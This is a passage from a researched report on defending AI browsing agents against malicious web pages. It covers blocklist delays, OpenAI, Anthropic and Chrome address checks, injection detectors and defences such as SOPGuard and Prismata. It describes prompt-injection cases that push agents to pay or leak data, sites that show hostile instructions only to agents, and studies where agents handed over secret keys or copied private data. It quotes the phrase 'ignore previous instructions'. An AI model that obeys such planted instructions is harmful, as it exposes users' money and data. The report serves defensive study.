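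Comparing the reports gives a few hints about what happens after detection. Unit 42 named one of the sites with the $5,000 request on 3 March 2026, and Forcepoint later listed it among its live examples. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* dates Forcepoint's discoveries to April, so the text apparently stayed online for about a month after Unit 42 published the address. The running-shoe site appears in Unit 42's March report and again in Zscaler's July list, as one of the ten linked sites. Zscaler doesn't say whether the site was still working by then.

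These intervals start when a company published its findings, so they exclude the time before anyone knew about the sites. They also don't show whether Safe Browsing or SmartScreen blocked the sites, because a site can stay online for months after a browser starts warning people about it.

The surveys are poorly suited to measuring the delay because an archive like Common Crawl rarely captures short-lived pages. Suppose a crawler visited each page once, at a random moment in a 30-day month. It would be certain to find a page that stayed up all month, but would have less than a 1% chance of finding one that existed for 5.46 hours, the median that Lee and colleagues measured for phishing addresses. In practice, the chance for a new page is even lower because the crawler must first find the address, usually through a link or a site's own index.

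Archives also leave out pages behind a login and most social media. Google planned a separate study of social media for that reason.

Searching for known phrases can also miss injections that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, and conclude that defenders should look for this pattern first. But many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly text of that type. The fake documentation in Zscaler's report presented the $3 payment as a routine step in fixing an error, and an instruction like that need not contain any of the usual phrases.

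This may be why the survey's list of purposes has no category for payments, although Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all found attempts to make agents pay. Such pages may have been too rare for their own category, or the search may have missed them. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound and note that the method could also miss instructions in other languages or inside images.

Looser searches wouldn't easily solve this, because the usual phrases already produce many false alarms. Fewer than half of the matches in Common Crawl were real injections. Most of Google's first matches were also false alarms, coming from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. Sewani explains that a filter has to consider the context, such as whether the text is hidden and whether it gives an order or quotes an example. That takes much more work per page than matching a phrase.

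So the figure of 8 pages in a million covers only pages that use familiar wording and stay online long enough for an archive to find them. The number of new pages made to attack particular agents is unknown, and so is the time it takes to detect one. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like *PhishTime* that uses test pages containing instructions for agents.

### Pages that show agents something else

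All of these surveys rely on a crawler receiving the same page as an agent. Some phishing sites already use cloaking to show crawlers a different page from the one victims see, and a site that could recognise AI agents could show a malicious page only to them.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured in *FP-Agent* how well a website can tell agents from people. Their aim was defensive, since site owners may want to limit automated visitors or charge them for access. They built a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome, each completed about a thousand sessions, and 56 students completed 546 in total. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the visitor in each session as a person or one of the seven agents.

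The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.82 using only characteristics of the visitor's browser, and 0.999 using only the visitor's behaviour on the site. F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications and equals 1 when there are none. Cloudflare's commercial bot-detection service, tested for comparison, detected only one of the seven agents.

The 0.82 may understate how well browser characteristics separate agents from people, because the classifier's main difficulty was telling three of the agents apart. But the agents ran on only a few computers and the students used their own, which could have made the groups look more distinct than they would be elsewhere. The near-perfect score for behaviour is also limited, because it comes from three tasks on one site with students from one university, and future agents may behave more like people. The experiment shows that the agents of early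 2026 were easy to recognise under controlled conditions, but it does not show that every website could recognise them equally well.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) had already demonstrated what a hostile site might do with this ability. Zychlinski set up an internal test site for the software company JFrog that showed people ordinary technical documentation but showed an AI coding agent a page asking for a secret key from the user's computer. The agent handed over the key with all three models tested, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

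The paper doesn't report how many times each model was tested. Hiding the request from people changes who can discover the attack, but the result doesn't show that it made the agents more likely to comply, because the paper has no comparison in which people and agents received the same page.

An outside scanner that isn't recognised as an agent would receive the harmless page and could correctly report nothing wrong. A suspicious user who opened the address would also see the harmless page, as would a reviewer at a blocklist company who followed up the report. More frequent scans wouldn't help, because each would receive the same harmless page. The malicious version could therefore go undetected indefinitely, however quickly the blocklist operator acts on evidence, because no evidence would reach it.

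The evidence would have to come from something the site treats as an agent. Zychlinski proposes decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to obtain data from them. He also proposes crawlers that vary how they present themselves, as *PhishParrot* does for phishing. A company that runs a real agent could also save what the agent received, so investigators would not have to rely on reopening the page.

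None of the surveys or company reports describes a confirmed case of criminals showing malicious instructions only to AI agents, but the surveys would have had difficulty finding one. Khodayari and colleagues say that Common Crawl would not capture such pages, and Zychlinski called for large-scale crawling to find out whether sites were already doing this. In the fraud cases that Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler found, the pages had shown their instructions to the companies' own scanners or researchers.

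## Address checks built into AI agents

Agent makers have also built their own address checks. OpenAI and Anthropic designed theirs mainly to stop agents from leaking private data through the addresses they open. Google protects Chrome's agent in several ways, including the ordinary Safe Browsing check.

A web address can leak data because opening it sends the whole address to the site's server, where the owner can read it in a log. Suppose the owner of the fake boot shop hides text on its page telling the agent to open another web address that ends with the user's home address. If the agent complied, the owner would learn where the user lives, even if the agent never filled in a form. The user might not notice, because agents open some web addresses in the background, for example to load an image.

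### OpenAI's check for public addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a check on the exact address rather than the site's reputation. OpenAI runs a crawler that finds public pages as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI's software compares it with the crawler's records.

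Suppose the agent is about to open a review of walking boots in an outdoor magazine, and the crawler recorded the review's exact address last month. The address matches, so the agent opens the page without asking. An address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's private data.

Now suppose a comment under the review tells the agent to open a URL on the commenter's own site that ends with the user's home address. The crawler has never come across that URL, so there is no match. OpenAI's software then either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. This would happen even if the crawler had recorded every other page on the site, because the software requires an exact match.

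If the crawler has already recorded the fake boot shop's page, the agent opens it like any other public page, because the crawler doesn't assess whether a shop is honest. If the page went live an hour ago and the crawler hasn't reached it, the check interrupts the agent, as it would for an honest shop that opened the same morning. Unlike a blocklist, the check stops unknown pages, so it may happen to protect an agent from some very new malicious ones. That protection ends when the crawler records the page, which could be long before anyone recognises the scam. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how soon the crawler finds new pages or how often users see the warning.

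OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. It says the check does not ensure that a page's content is trustworthy, and that a page may still be designed to deceive the user or contain harmful instructions.

Even the narrower guarantee has gaps. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, small amounts of information can still leak, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. The researcher reported the underlying problem in early 2023. OpenAI added a first version of the check that December and strengthened it around August 2025, but the researcher found it missing from the macOS and iOS apps. A new feature could also lack the check if its developers don't know it exists. LayerX's results for Comet suggest a similar failure, in which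 the browser apparently didn't use an available blocklist.

### Anthropic's rule for web_fetch

Anthropic's web_fetch, a tool that lets its Claude models open web pages, uses a simpler rule that doesn't require a record of the public web. Claude can open only exact addresses that the user has supplied or Anthropic's search tool has returned, not addresses it composes itself.

When Anthropic launched the tool, the rule also let web_fetch open addresses that appeared in pages it had already fetched, as Willison (2025) noted that September. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a gap that the researcher Ayush Paul had found in this part of the rule. Paul's test site had obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped web_fetch from opening links found in the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no bounty, saying that it had already identified the problem internally.

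Willison was writing about the Claude chat product, so his account doesn't show whether Anthropic made the same change to the version it offers developers. In its developer documentation, *web fetch tool*, Anthropic had already warned of a "residual risk" of leaks. It advised developers worried about leaks to turn the tool off, limit how many fetches it makes or restrict it to known safe domains.

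The stricter rule probably makes the tool less convenient. For example, an agent reading a page about a pair of boots can't follow the page's link to the delivery terms unless a search has returned that address or the user has supplied it.

Like OpenAI's check, the rule does not assess the page itself. web_fetch can open the fake boot shop if it ranks highly in a search, as one of the scam sites in Zscaler's report was designed to do.

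### What an allow-list costs

OpenAI also considered an allow-list, a list of the addresses an agent may open, with all others refused or referred to the user. It concluded that a list of well-known sites would help but not be enough. Many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an agent could start on a trusted site and end up on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them without thinking.

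Software can handle redirects by checking every address along the way, but making the list of allowed sites long enough is harder. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic. If an agent's visits followed the same pattern and a task required three unrelated sites, only one task in eight would stay entirely within those 3,000 domains. Visits within a task are rarely unrelated, so this is only a rough illustration. It suggests that a shopping agent would very often have to refuse a site or consult its user, and that small honest shops would lose the most business.

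An allow-list makes more sense for an agent with a narrow job, such as checking stock on four suppliers' sites. But it doesn't protect the agent from hostile text that a third party has posted on a listed site, such as the review on the retailer's page in the earlier example.

### Chrome's layers

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google protects the AI agent in its browser. Safe Browsing and a scam detector on the user's device check pages, as they do when a person browses. A classifier also checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injection, and Chrome stops the agent from acting on content the classifier flags.

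A separate model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes against the user's request and can veto the action. It receives a description of the action but not the page's content, so hidden text on the page can't influence it directly. The disadvantage is that it has less information about the situation than the agent does.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites where the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Before Chrome adds a site, a component that sees no web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. Chrome does not show the model frames from unrelated sites, such as many advertisements. However, the first release tracked only the sites where the agent could act. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limits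 on sites but did not specify whether Chrome had begun to restrict reading separately. If the model composes an address itself, Chrome opens it only if it is a known public address, a check similar to OpenAI's.

The last layer is the user's approval. Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent will "try to pause", in Parker's words, which is a weaker commitment. Berschadski describes human approval of high-stakes actions as a requirement.

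Some of these layers work only if they recognise a malicious page, while others can limit the harm from one that nobody has recognised.

| Layer in Chrome | What it judges | Must it recognise a bad page? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing and scam detection | Whether the page is malicious | Yes |
| Injection classifier | Whether the page tries to manipulate the model | Yes |
| User Alignment Critic | Whether the action fits the user's request | No |
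| Limits on sites | Whether the site is relevant to the task | No |
| Public-address check | Whether the address is publicly known | No |
| User confirmation | Whether the step is sensitive | No, but the user may have to |

Suppose the fake boot shop is on no blocklist and the classifier misses its hidden text. If that text tells the agent to open the user's email, the critic can veto the action because it has nothing to do with buying boots, and the limits on sites should keep the agent out of the email account. But if the agent just orders the boots, the critic has no grounds for a veto, because the user asked for them, and the limits on sites don't help, because the shop is relevant to the task. The only remaining check is the pause before payment, when the user has to recognise a scam that the blocklist and the agent both missed.

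The layers that limit harm are therefore much better at stopping an agent from being diverted than at stopping a scam that fits the user's request. Scams of that kind also deceived the agents in *ScamWorld* most often. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach, but neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a success rate for any of Chrome's layers.

### How often injection detectors are wrong

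In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five other injection detectors on 500 pages with injected instructions and 500 clean ones, divided equally among five kinds of site. The table shows the averaged results.

| Detector | Injected pages missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0.2% | 26% |
| WARD | 0.6% | 33% |
| PromptArmor | 4% | 29% |
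| BrowseSafe | 55% | 28% |
| DataSentinel | 79% | 22% |

The three detectors that caught nearly all the injected pages also flagged more than a quarter of the clean ones. At WebSentinel's false-alarm rate, an agent that visited ten clean pages would have about a 95% chance of having at least one flagged.

Chrome's classifier was not in the test and may be more accurate. The injected pages were mostly synthetic while the clean ones came from the real web, so the error rates could differ on a more natural mix of pages. But false alarms on this scale are a good reason to want defences that don't depend on recognising the attack.

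### Keeping one site's data off another

Wang and colleagues built one such defence, SOPGuard, which is based on the same-origin policy. This long-standing browser rule stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. An AI agent can accidentally bypass the rule because what it read on one site stays in its memory when it types on the next.

The researchers tested this by having agents handle private information on one page, such as an airline booking, and then visit a second page containing instructions to reveal it. OpenAI's Atlas browser copied the exact information to the second page in 99 of 150 runs. On attacker-owned forms, it did so in 29 of 30. These rates are far higher than the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for injections already on the web, because the researchers wrote these instructions for the test and the agents could act on them.

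SOPGuard intervenes as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the site it came from.
2. When the agent summarises or combines data, the result inherits the labels. The agent's own model works out which data it used.
3. When the agent is about to type something into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's site.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the user to approve or refuse.

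In an open-source AI browser, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised copying to zero in the main tests. It made tasks 2% to 6% slower, and the average score on ordinary tasks fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Attacks aimed at the labelling step succeeded slightly more often. The protection also relies on the user to refuse when prompted.

This defence works even when the attacker owns the page. If the agent had seen the user's other addresses in an online account, SOPGuard would prompt the user before the agent typed them into the fake boot shop's form. A card number that the user had included in the request wouldn't have come from a website and would have no label, so SOPGuard would presumably not prompt the user about it, and the fake shop could still take the payment.

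### Hostile text on honest sites

Other systems from 2026 limit what text from reviewers, advertisers and other outsiders can make an agent do on a legitimate site.

Nikolić and colleagues hide untrusted text from the agent. On an outdoor retailer's page, the agent would see the product names and buttons, but a labelled placeholder would replace each review. To find out whether a reviewer's boots had leaked, the agent would ask a second model to read the review. That model can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A hostile review might cause a wrong answer, but its instructions could never reach the agent as text. This guarantee holds only if every piece of untrusted content has the correct label.

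*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the agent can do as well as what it can read. For each button or field, a model determines whether the user's task requires it. The model receives only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. Prismata also uses structural clues, such as a "Reviews" heading, to decide how to treat the text below before reading it. It removes outsiders' text that the task doesn't need and makes the rest of their text read-only. In a sample of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real pages, about 0.1% were in a position where neither method could exclude the attacker's influence.

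*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) introduced INTACT in October. INTACT shows the model one page element at a time, and the model can act only on that element. If a comment tells the agent to press a button elsewhere on the page, the model can't do so, because the comment itself has nothing to press. INTACT also records which company's script created each element and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

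| System | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Effect on ordinary tasks | Price of running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content masking | 17% | 0% | Some need the user's approval | 1.05 to 1.84 times |
| Prismata | 85.5% | 0.7% | Completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6% | About 1.5 times |
| INTACT | 73.1% | 12.8%, as requests for consent | 3.7% lost functionality | 2.1 times, for planning |

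These results can't be used to rank the systems because each study used different attacks. Iqbal even told the model to obey injected instructions, to find out what a fully deceived agent could still do. INTACT would have asked the user for consent before carrying out the 12.8% of attacks that got past its planner.

The 0% attack success rate for content masking comes from a test with only 12 attack goals, so the defence's design is stronger evidence that it works than the test result. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately mislabelled one element as trusted, the success rate rose to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on prompting alone. Automatic labelling is therefore risky, because a language model that labelled pages from their structure missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted content on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab, though none on Reddit. The strict guarantee depends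 on site owners labelling their own pages. In the researchers' experience, each site needs only 15 to 30 rules, but every owner would have to write them.

Masking did not reduce the number of tasks completed on the researchers' own test sites. On GitLab, four of the 41 task types required free text from hidden content, such as a contributor's name. The agent could finish these only after the user read and approved the text.

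With Prismata, the agent completed about a ninth fewer ordinary tasks. Under attack, it completed 23.0% of tasks, compared with 4.5% for an unprotected agent, because the attacks no longer diverted it from them. The total time spent on requests to language models rose about two and a half times, but some requests ran simultaneously, so users' waiting time may have risen less.

INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for a planner that read the whole page at once. Iqbal estimates that running more of the steps in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The 3.7% figure for lost functionality may be too low, because it comes from a language model's comparison of plans that nobody carried out, and the comparison was inconclusive for about a third of them. The model rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9%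 of the ordinary planner's. Users would see few interruptions, because about nine in ten ordinary tasks involved no third-party element that required consent.

Iqbal also found a weakness in defences that rely on the browser to identify third-party content. When a third party's script writes something into a page, the browser treats it as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, the browser treated 58.7% of third-party elements this way. Chrome's rule of hiding frames that come from unrelated sites wouldn't catch such content, while masking and Prismata would catch it only if a label or clue in the page showed that it came from a third party.

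All three systems depend on the site's owner being honest. They could protect an agent from the hostile review on the genuine retailer's site, but not from the owner of the fake boot shop, who controls everything on the page. Nikolić and colleagues consider a malicious site unsafe to visit even with masking. They suggest using masking on an allow-list of trusted domains, and defences without guarantees on unknown pages.

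## What the measured delays mean for an agent's visit

A blocklist protects an agent from a malicious page only if the page is already listed when the agent arrives. The table gives the main measurements of how many malicious pages the lists cover and how long they take to add them.

| Study | What it sampled | Clock starts when | Coverage | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, 2026 | 4,042 new scam sites | the team's detector finds the site | Google: 16.3% at first check, 33.0% after seven days | Medians of 30 to 142 hours, depending on the type of scam | The team reported every site |
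| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 286,237 phishing addresses | APWG lists the address | Google: 18.4% | Median 5.8 hours | The delay covers only addresses that Google listed |
| *PhishTime*, 2020 | Undisguised test phishing sites | the team reports the new site | Google: 92.9% after seven days | Median 57 minutes | Reports arrived as soon as the sites went live |
| Pourmohamad and colleagues, 2023 data | Test phishing pages without cloaking | the test begins | Google: 10% within an hour, 51% after seven days | Close to seven days, if unlisted pages count | The pages had no victims to report them |
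| Bell and colleagues, 2019 | Malware links on Twitter | the team sees the first tweet | Only links that Google listed | Medians of 8.5 and 11 days | A few domains supplied many of the links |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, 2025 | 690,502 phishing domains | the owner registers the domain | Only domains already on a list | Median 42.4 days to reach APWG's list | Includes time before any page existed |
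| Oest and colleagues, 2020 | Victims of pages imitating one company | the first victim arrives | 63% of victims came before detection | Average of 8 hours 44 minutes to reach a feed | Leaves out pages that nobody ever found |

The rows for Kaur, *PhishTime* and Pourmohamad can be compared, with some care, because all three show how much of a sample Google's list covered after seven days. Coverage ranges from 33% to 93%, and much of the difference comes from the kind of page sampled. *PhishTime*'s sites imitated PayPal's login page. The most similar sites in the October 2026 study impersonated banks and card companies, and Google's list covered 69.8% of them. Comparing only those sites with *PhishTime*'s removes about three fifths of the gap between the two studies.

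Google's 16.3% and 18.4% look alike, but the resemblance is a coincidence. The first is coverage at one early moment, while the second counts every listing Google made during five months of data collection. (The 5.8-hour median in the same row can't be exact. Lee and colleagues give medians of 4.89 hours for direct links and 5.73 for redirected ones, and the median for both together can't be higher than either.)

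The 42.4 days can't be compared with any other row, because no other study starts at registration. The 63% counts people, not pages.

An agent's developer would want to know Google's coverage of every kind of malicious page, timed from when each page went live, but no row in the table measures this. The October 2026 study comes closest, because it covers many kinds of scam and its method of finding sites didn't require waiting for a victim's report.

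### The share of visits that a list leaves unprotected

Coverage changes over time, so an agent's exposure depends on when it visits. Let F(t) be the share of malicious pages on the list at time t, and v(t) the share of all visits to those pages that happen at time t. Then:

Unprotected share = sum over all t of v(t) × (1 − F(t))

The formula multiplies the visits at each moment by the share of pages still missing from the list, then adds up the results. With Google's figures from October 2026, F, the share of pages on the list, is 16.3% at discovery and 33.0% a week later. So 83.7% of visits would be unprotected if they all came at discovery, and 67.0% if they all came a week later. An even split between the two times gives about 75%. Coverage grew during the week, so any other pattern of visits within it also gives a result between 67.0% and 83.7%.

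The range depends heavily on the type of scam and somewhat on the protection system:

| Sites and protection | All visits at discovery | All visits a week later |
|---|---|---|
| All scams, Google | 83.7% | 67.0% |
| All scams, Norton | 79.9% | 53.9% |
| Bank and card company impersonation, Google | 55.9% | 30.2% |
| Online purchase scams, Google | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| Home improvement scams, Google | 95.2% | 88.0% |

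These results rest on four assumptions:

- Every site receives the same number of visits. If lists catch busy sites sooner, they protect a larger share of visits than of sites.
- No visit comes before the researchers found the site. Earlier visits would probably have had less protection.
- The agent's software protects it as well as Chrome does with Enhanced Protection turned on. Without any address check, F is zero and every visit is unprotected.
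- Google would have listed as many sites without the researchers' reports. It would probably have listed fewer, which makes the 67.0% too low.

"Unprotected" here means only that the list gives no warning. The agent may still recognise the scam, and limits on what it can do may prevent the harm.

The formula also ignores sites that have gone offline. By the end of the week, 41.3% of the sites were unavailable, and the types of scam that Google listed most often also went offline most often. The sites still working were therefore more likely to be ones Google had missed. If listing and removal were unrelated within each of the study's 17 categories, about 71% of the working sites were unlisted after a week, not 67%.

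The victim timeline from *Sunrise to Sunset* is a simple case of the same formula. If F is zero until detection and 100% afterwards, the unprotected share is the 63% of victims who came before detection. Because so many victims arrive early, small changes in F matter. Common evasion techniques caused delays of up to about three hours, which could mean as many as 20% more victims, according to *PhishTime*.

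### Why earlier visitors protect later ones

Blocklists are built largely from pages that have already reached somebody. A recipient forwards a suspicious email, a browser reports a page that looks like phishing, or a customer complains that an order never arrived. Listing the page then helps everyone who opens it later.

Suppose that each visit has a probability p of getting the page listed, and that the listing takes effect immediately. The first visitor is always unprotected. The second is unprotected if the first visit led to nothing, which has probability 1 − p. The third is unprotected with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up for N visitors and dividing by N gives the expected unprotected share:

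(1 − (1 − p)^N) / (p × N)

| Visitors to the page | Unprotected if p is 1% | Unprotected if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 96% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% |

If each visit has a 1% chance of getting a malicious page listed, a page with 1,000 visitors reaches about 100 before it is listed, and the list protects the other 900. A page with ten visitors has about a 90% chance of never being listed.

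Real lists do worse than this, partly because listing takes time. A verdict on one address also may not cover the address the next visitor opens. In eight of the twenty largest campaigns that Oest and colleagues examined, the site sent each visitor to a different address. Sites on reused domains weren't always detected quickly either. *PhishTime* found that evasive test sites on reused domains took up to 1 hour and 20 minutes longer to reach the lists than undisguised sites did.

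The fake boot shop adds another delay, because a customer who pays on Monday has no reason to complain until the boots fail to arrive, which could be two weeks later.

Zychlinski showed that a site can serve AI agents a page that other visitors don't see. If 1,000 people and ten agents open such a site, only the ten agents' visits can reveal the attack, because the people see nothing wrong to report. The table's row for ten visitors therefore applies. The value of p may also be below 1%, because a user who never looked at the page may not connect a later loss with it. If the attacker made the page for a single agent, that agent is the first visitor and the list can't protect it.

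This argument is an inference from how lists learn, because no published study appears to have measured the delay for such pages.

### What lists do cheaply

Most malicious pages an agent visits may be neither new nor designed to target it. Blocklists are well suited to mass campaigns, which have many visitors and reuse the same servers and domains. *Sunrise to Sunset* found that a few large attacks drew most of the victims and that browser warnings were eventually very effective.

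Safe Browsing also rarely interrupts users. In March 2024, Li and Bawa reported that it covered more than five billion devices. Each day it assessed more than ten billion addresses and files and showed more than three million warnings, or roughly one for every 3,300 assessments. These figures don't show what share of malicious pages it caught, and Google gave no cost figure.

Spotting one malicious page can sometimes protect people from hundreds of others. Chiba and colleagues started from a single address in each campaign and found an average of 751 more, most of which were later flagged by at least one security engine. A few huge campaigns may have raised that average, with many others being small.

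An agent should have a blocklist check, even if the check misses most new scams. Leaving it out would expose the agent to thousands of known malicious pages for almost no gain in convenience. But a blocklist saves work by using one detection to protect many visits, and an attack on a single agent involves no other visits to protect.

### Learning from many agents' visits

A company that runs millions of agents could raise p, because its software handles every page they open and it can keep a copy of what they received. If each visit had a 50% chance of recognising a malicious page, the unprotected share of a page's ten visitors would fall from 96% to 20%. The agents would no longer depend on a person noticing something wrong, so this would work even for a page that only agents can see, as long as several of the company's agents visited it.

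Fewer agents would be unprotected if companies shared their verdicts. Suppose that p is 50% and 100 agents visit a page, 20 from each of five companies. If the companies share one list, about two agents are unprotected. If each company keeps its own list, about ten are, because each company has to learn about the page from its own first visitors.

The closest real example is the financial company in Oest and colleagues' study, which could see visits to phishing pages in its own logs. The researchers estimated that searching those logs for suspicious addresses, including ones that no feed had reported, could have added 7.28% to the visits in their data. The gain is modest, and they calculated it afterwards instead of testing it during the attacks, but it shows that a company can find some unreported pages in its own traffic.

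Evidence also suggests that a report is more useful when it includes a record of what a visitor saw, as *PhishTime* found with cloaked sites. Kaur and colleagues sent a detailed account of the evidence with each report. The 12 hosting providers that commented valued the reports for pointing out deceptive behaviour their own analysts had missed and for reducing the time needed to check a site.

The reports helped less with scams that don't steal passwords. These scams made up about 88% of the sites that none of the four protection services had blocked at the first check, but only 73% of the 412 cases in which a service confirmed that a report had helped it.

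Companies don't share as many malicious addresses as they could. Lee and colleagues suggest that Google missed many addresses on APWG's list because it isn't an APWG member and can't see the data, and they cite earlier work showing that blocklists don't exchange their addresses. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* recommends better synchronisation between lists for the same reason.

Faster sharing also has risks. Detectors of hidden instructions often flag clean pages. If one company's agents passed these verdicts straight to everyone else, a single mistake could cut an honest shop off from every agent. A second check would prevent many of these errors but would take time. A shared copy of a page might also contain the user's name or order history. Oest and colleagues want companies to exchange more evidence about phishing, but only with consent and privacy protections.

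No agent maker appears to have published how quickly it detects malicious pages from its agents' visits, or how soon it shares its verdicts with others. The case for shared detection among agents is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from phishing and scams aimed at people.

### Waiting before a visit

An agent that isn't in a hurry could put off visiting an unfamiliar site. In the October 2026 study, waiting a week would have helped because more of the scams were on Google's list by then and more were offline. Assuming, as before, that listing and removal are unrelated within each type of scam, the share of sites that were both working and unlisted fell from about 70% to about 41%.

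Shorter waits can help with phishing. More than half of the addresses that Lee and colleagues followed were offline by the next day, so an agent that waited until then would not have reached those pages.

Both results probably overstate how well waiting would work as a general policy. Kaur's team reported every scam to its hosting provider, and Lee's addresses were already on APWG's list, so somebody had found all of these pages. A page that nobody has found is no safer after a week. Waiting also relies partly on other visitors being exposed to the page first. If every agent waited, a page that showed its malicious version only to agents would produce no evidence during the delay, unless a scanner passed as an agent.

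Many tasks can't be delayed a week either. A user may accept that wait when buying boots, but not when buying a train ticket for tomorrow.

### What refusing new domains would cost

A stricter agent could refuse all new domains, and the October 2026 study gives a rough estimate of how many other sites this would block. Kaur and colleagues examined 552,809 live sites from the certificate logs and confirmed that 4,042 were scams. Blocking the whole group would have stopped all 4,042 scams but also blocked 548,767 other sites, or about 136 for each scam.

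The researchers looked only for scams, so some of the other sites may have carried malware or instructions for agents. They may also have missed some scams, but counting the estimated 270 or so would lower the ratio only to 127, and even counting 1,500 would lower it only to around 100.

The ratio is based on sites rather than visits, and many new sites have hardly any visitors, so a user wouldn't necessarily see 136 refusals for each scam avoided. Some of the certificates were also renewals for older domains, which an age rule would have let through.

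The agent could ask the user instead of refusing, but people also find these judgements hard. In another part of the study, two experienced reviewers had up to two minutes to assess each of 120 sites, half of them scams. They identified 37 of the 60 scams and wrongly flagged four of the 60 harmless sites. With 136 harmless sites for every scam, the same error rates would mean rejecting about nine harmless sites for each scam they saw and still missing more than a third of the scams. The harmless sites offered services similar to the scams', so ordinary new sites might cause fewer errors. However, most users have less experience than the reviewers and wouldn't spend two minutes on each site.

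A rule could instead block cheap domain endings. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, four endings that cost about a dollar per domain (.top, .xyz, .shop and .online) accounted for 24% of APWG's phishing domains. Blocking them would have missed about three quarters of the phishing domains, including the 31% that used .com. The study doesn't count legitimate domains with the same endings, so it can't show how many small shops the rule would block.

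Any rule based on age would also miss hacked sites, pages on shared platforms and domains that criminals had left unused for a while, such as the one used by the fake boot shop.

A less restrictive version would let the agent read new sites but require the user's approval before it pays or enters personal details on them. That would affect fewer of the 136 harmless sites, because many of them presumably ask for neither, though no published figure shows how many. The user would still have to recognise a fake shop at the checkout. The rule also wouldn't apply if text on a new page sent the agent to a payment page on Stripe's or PayPal's own domain.
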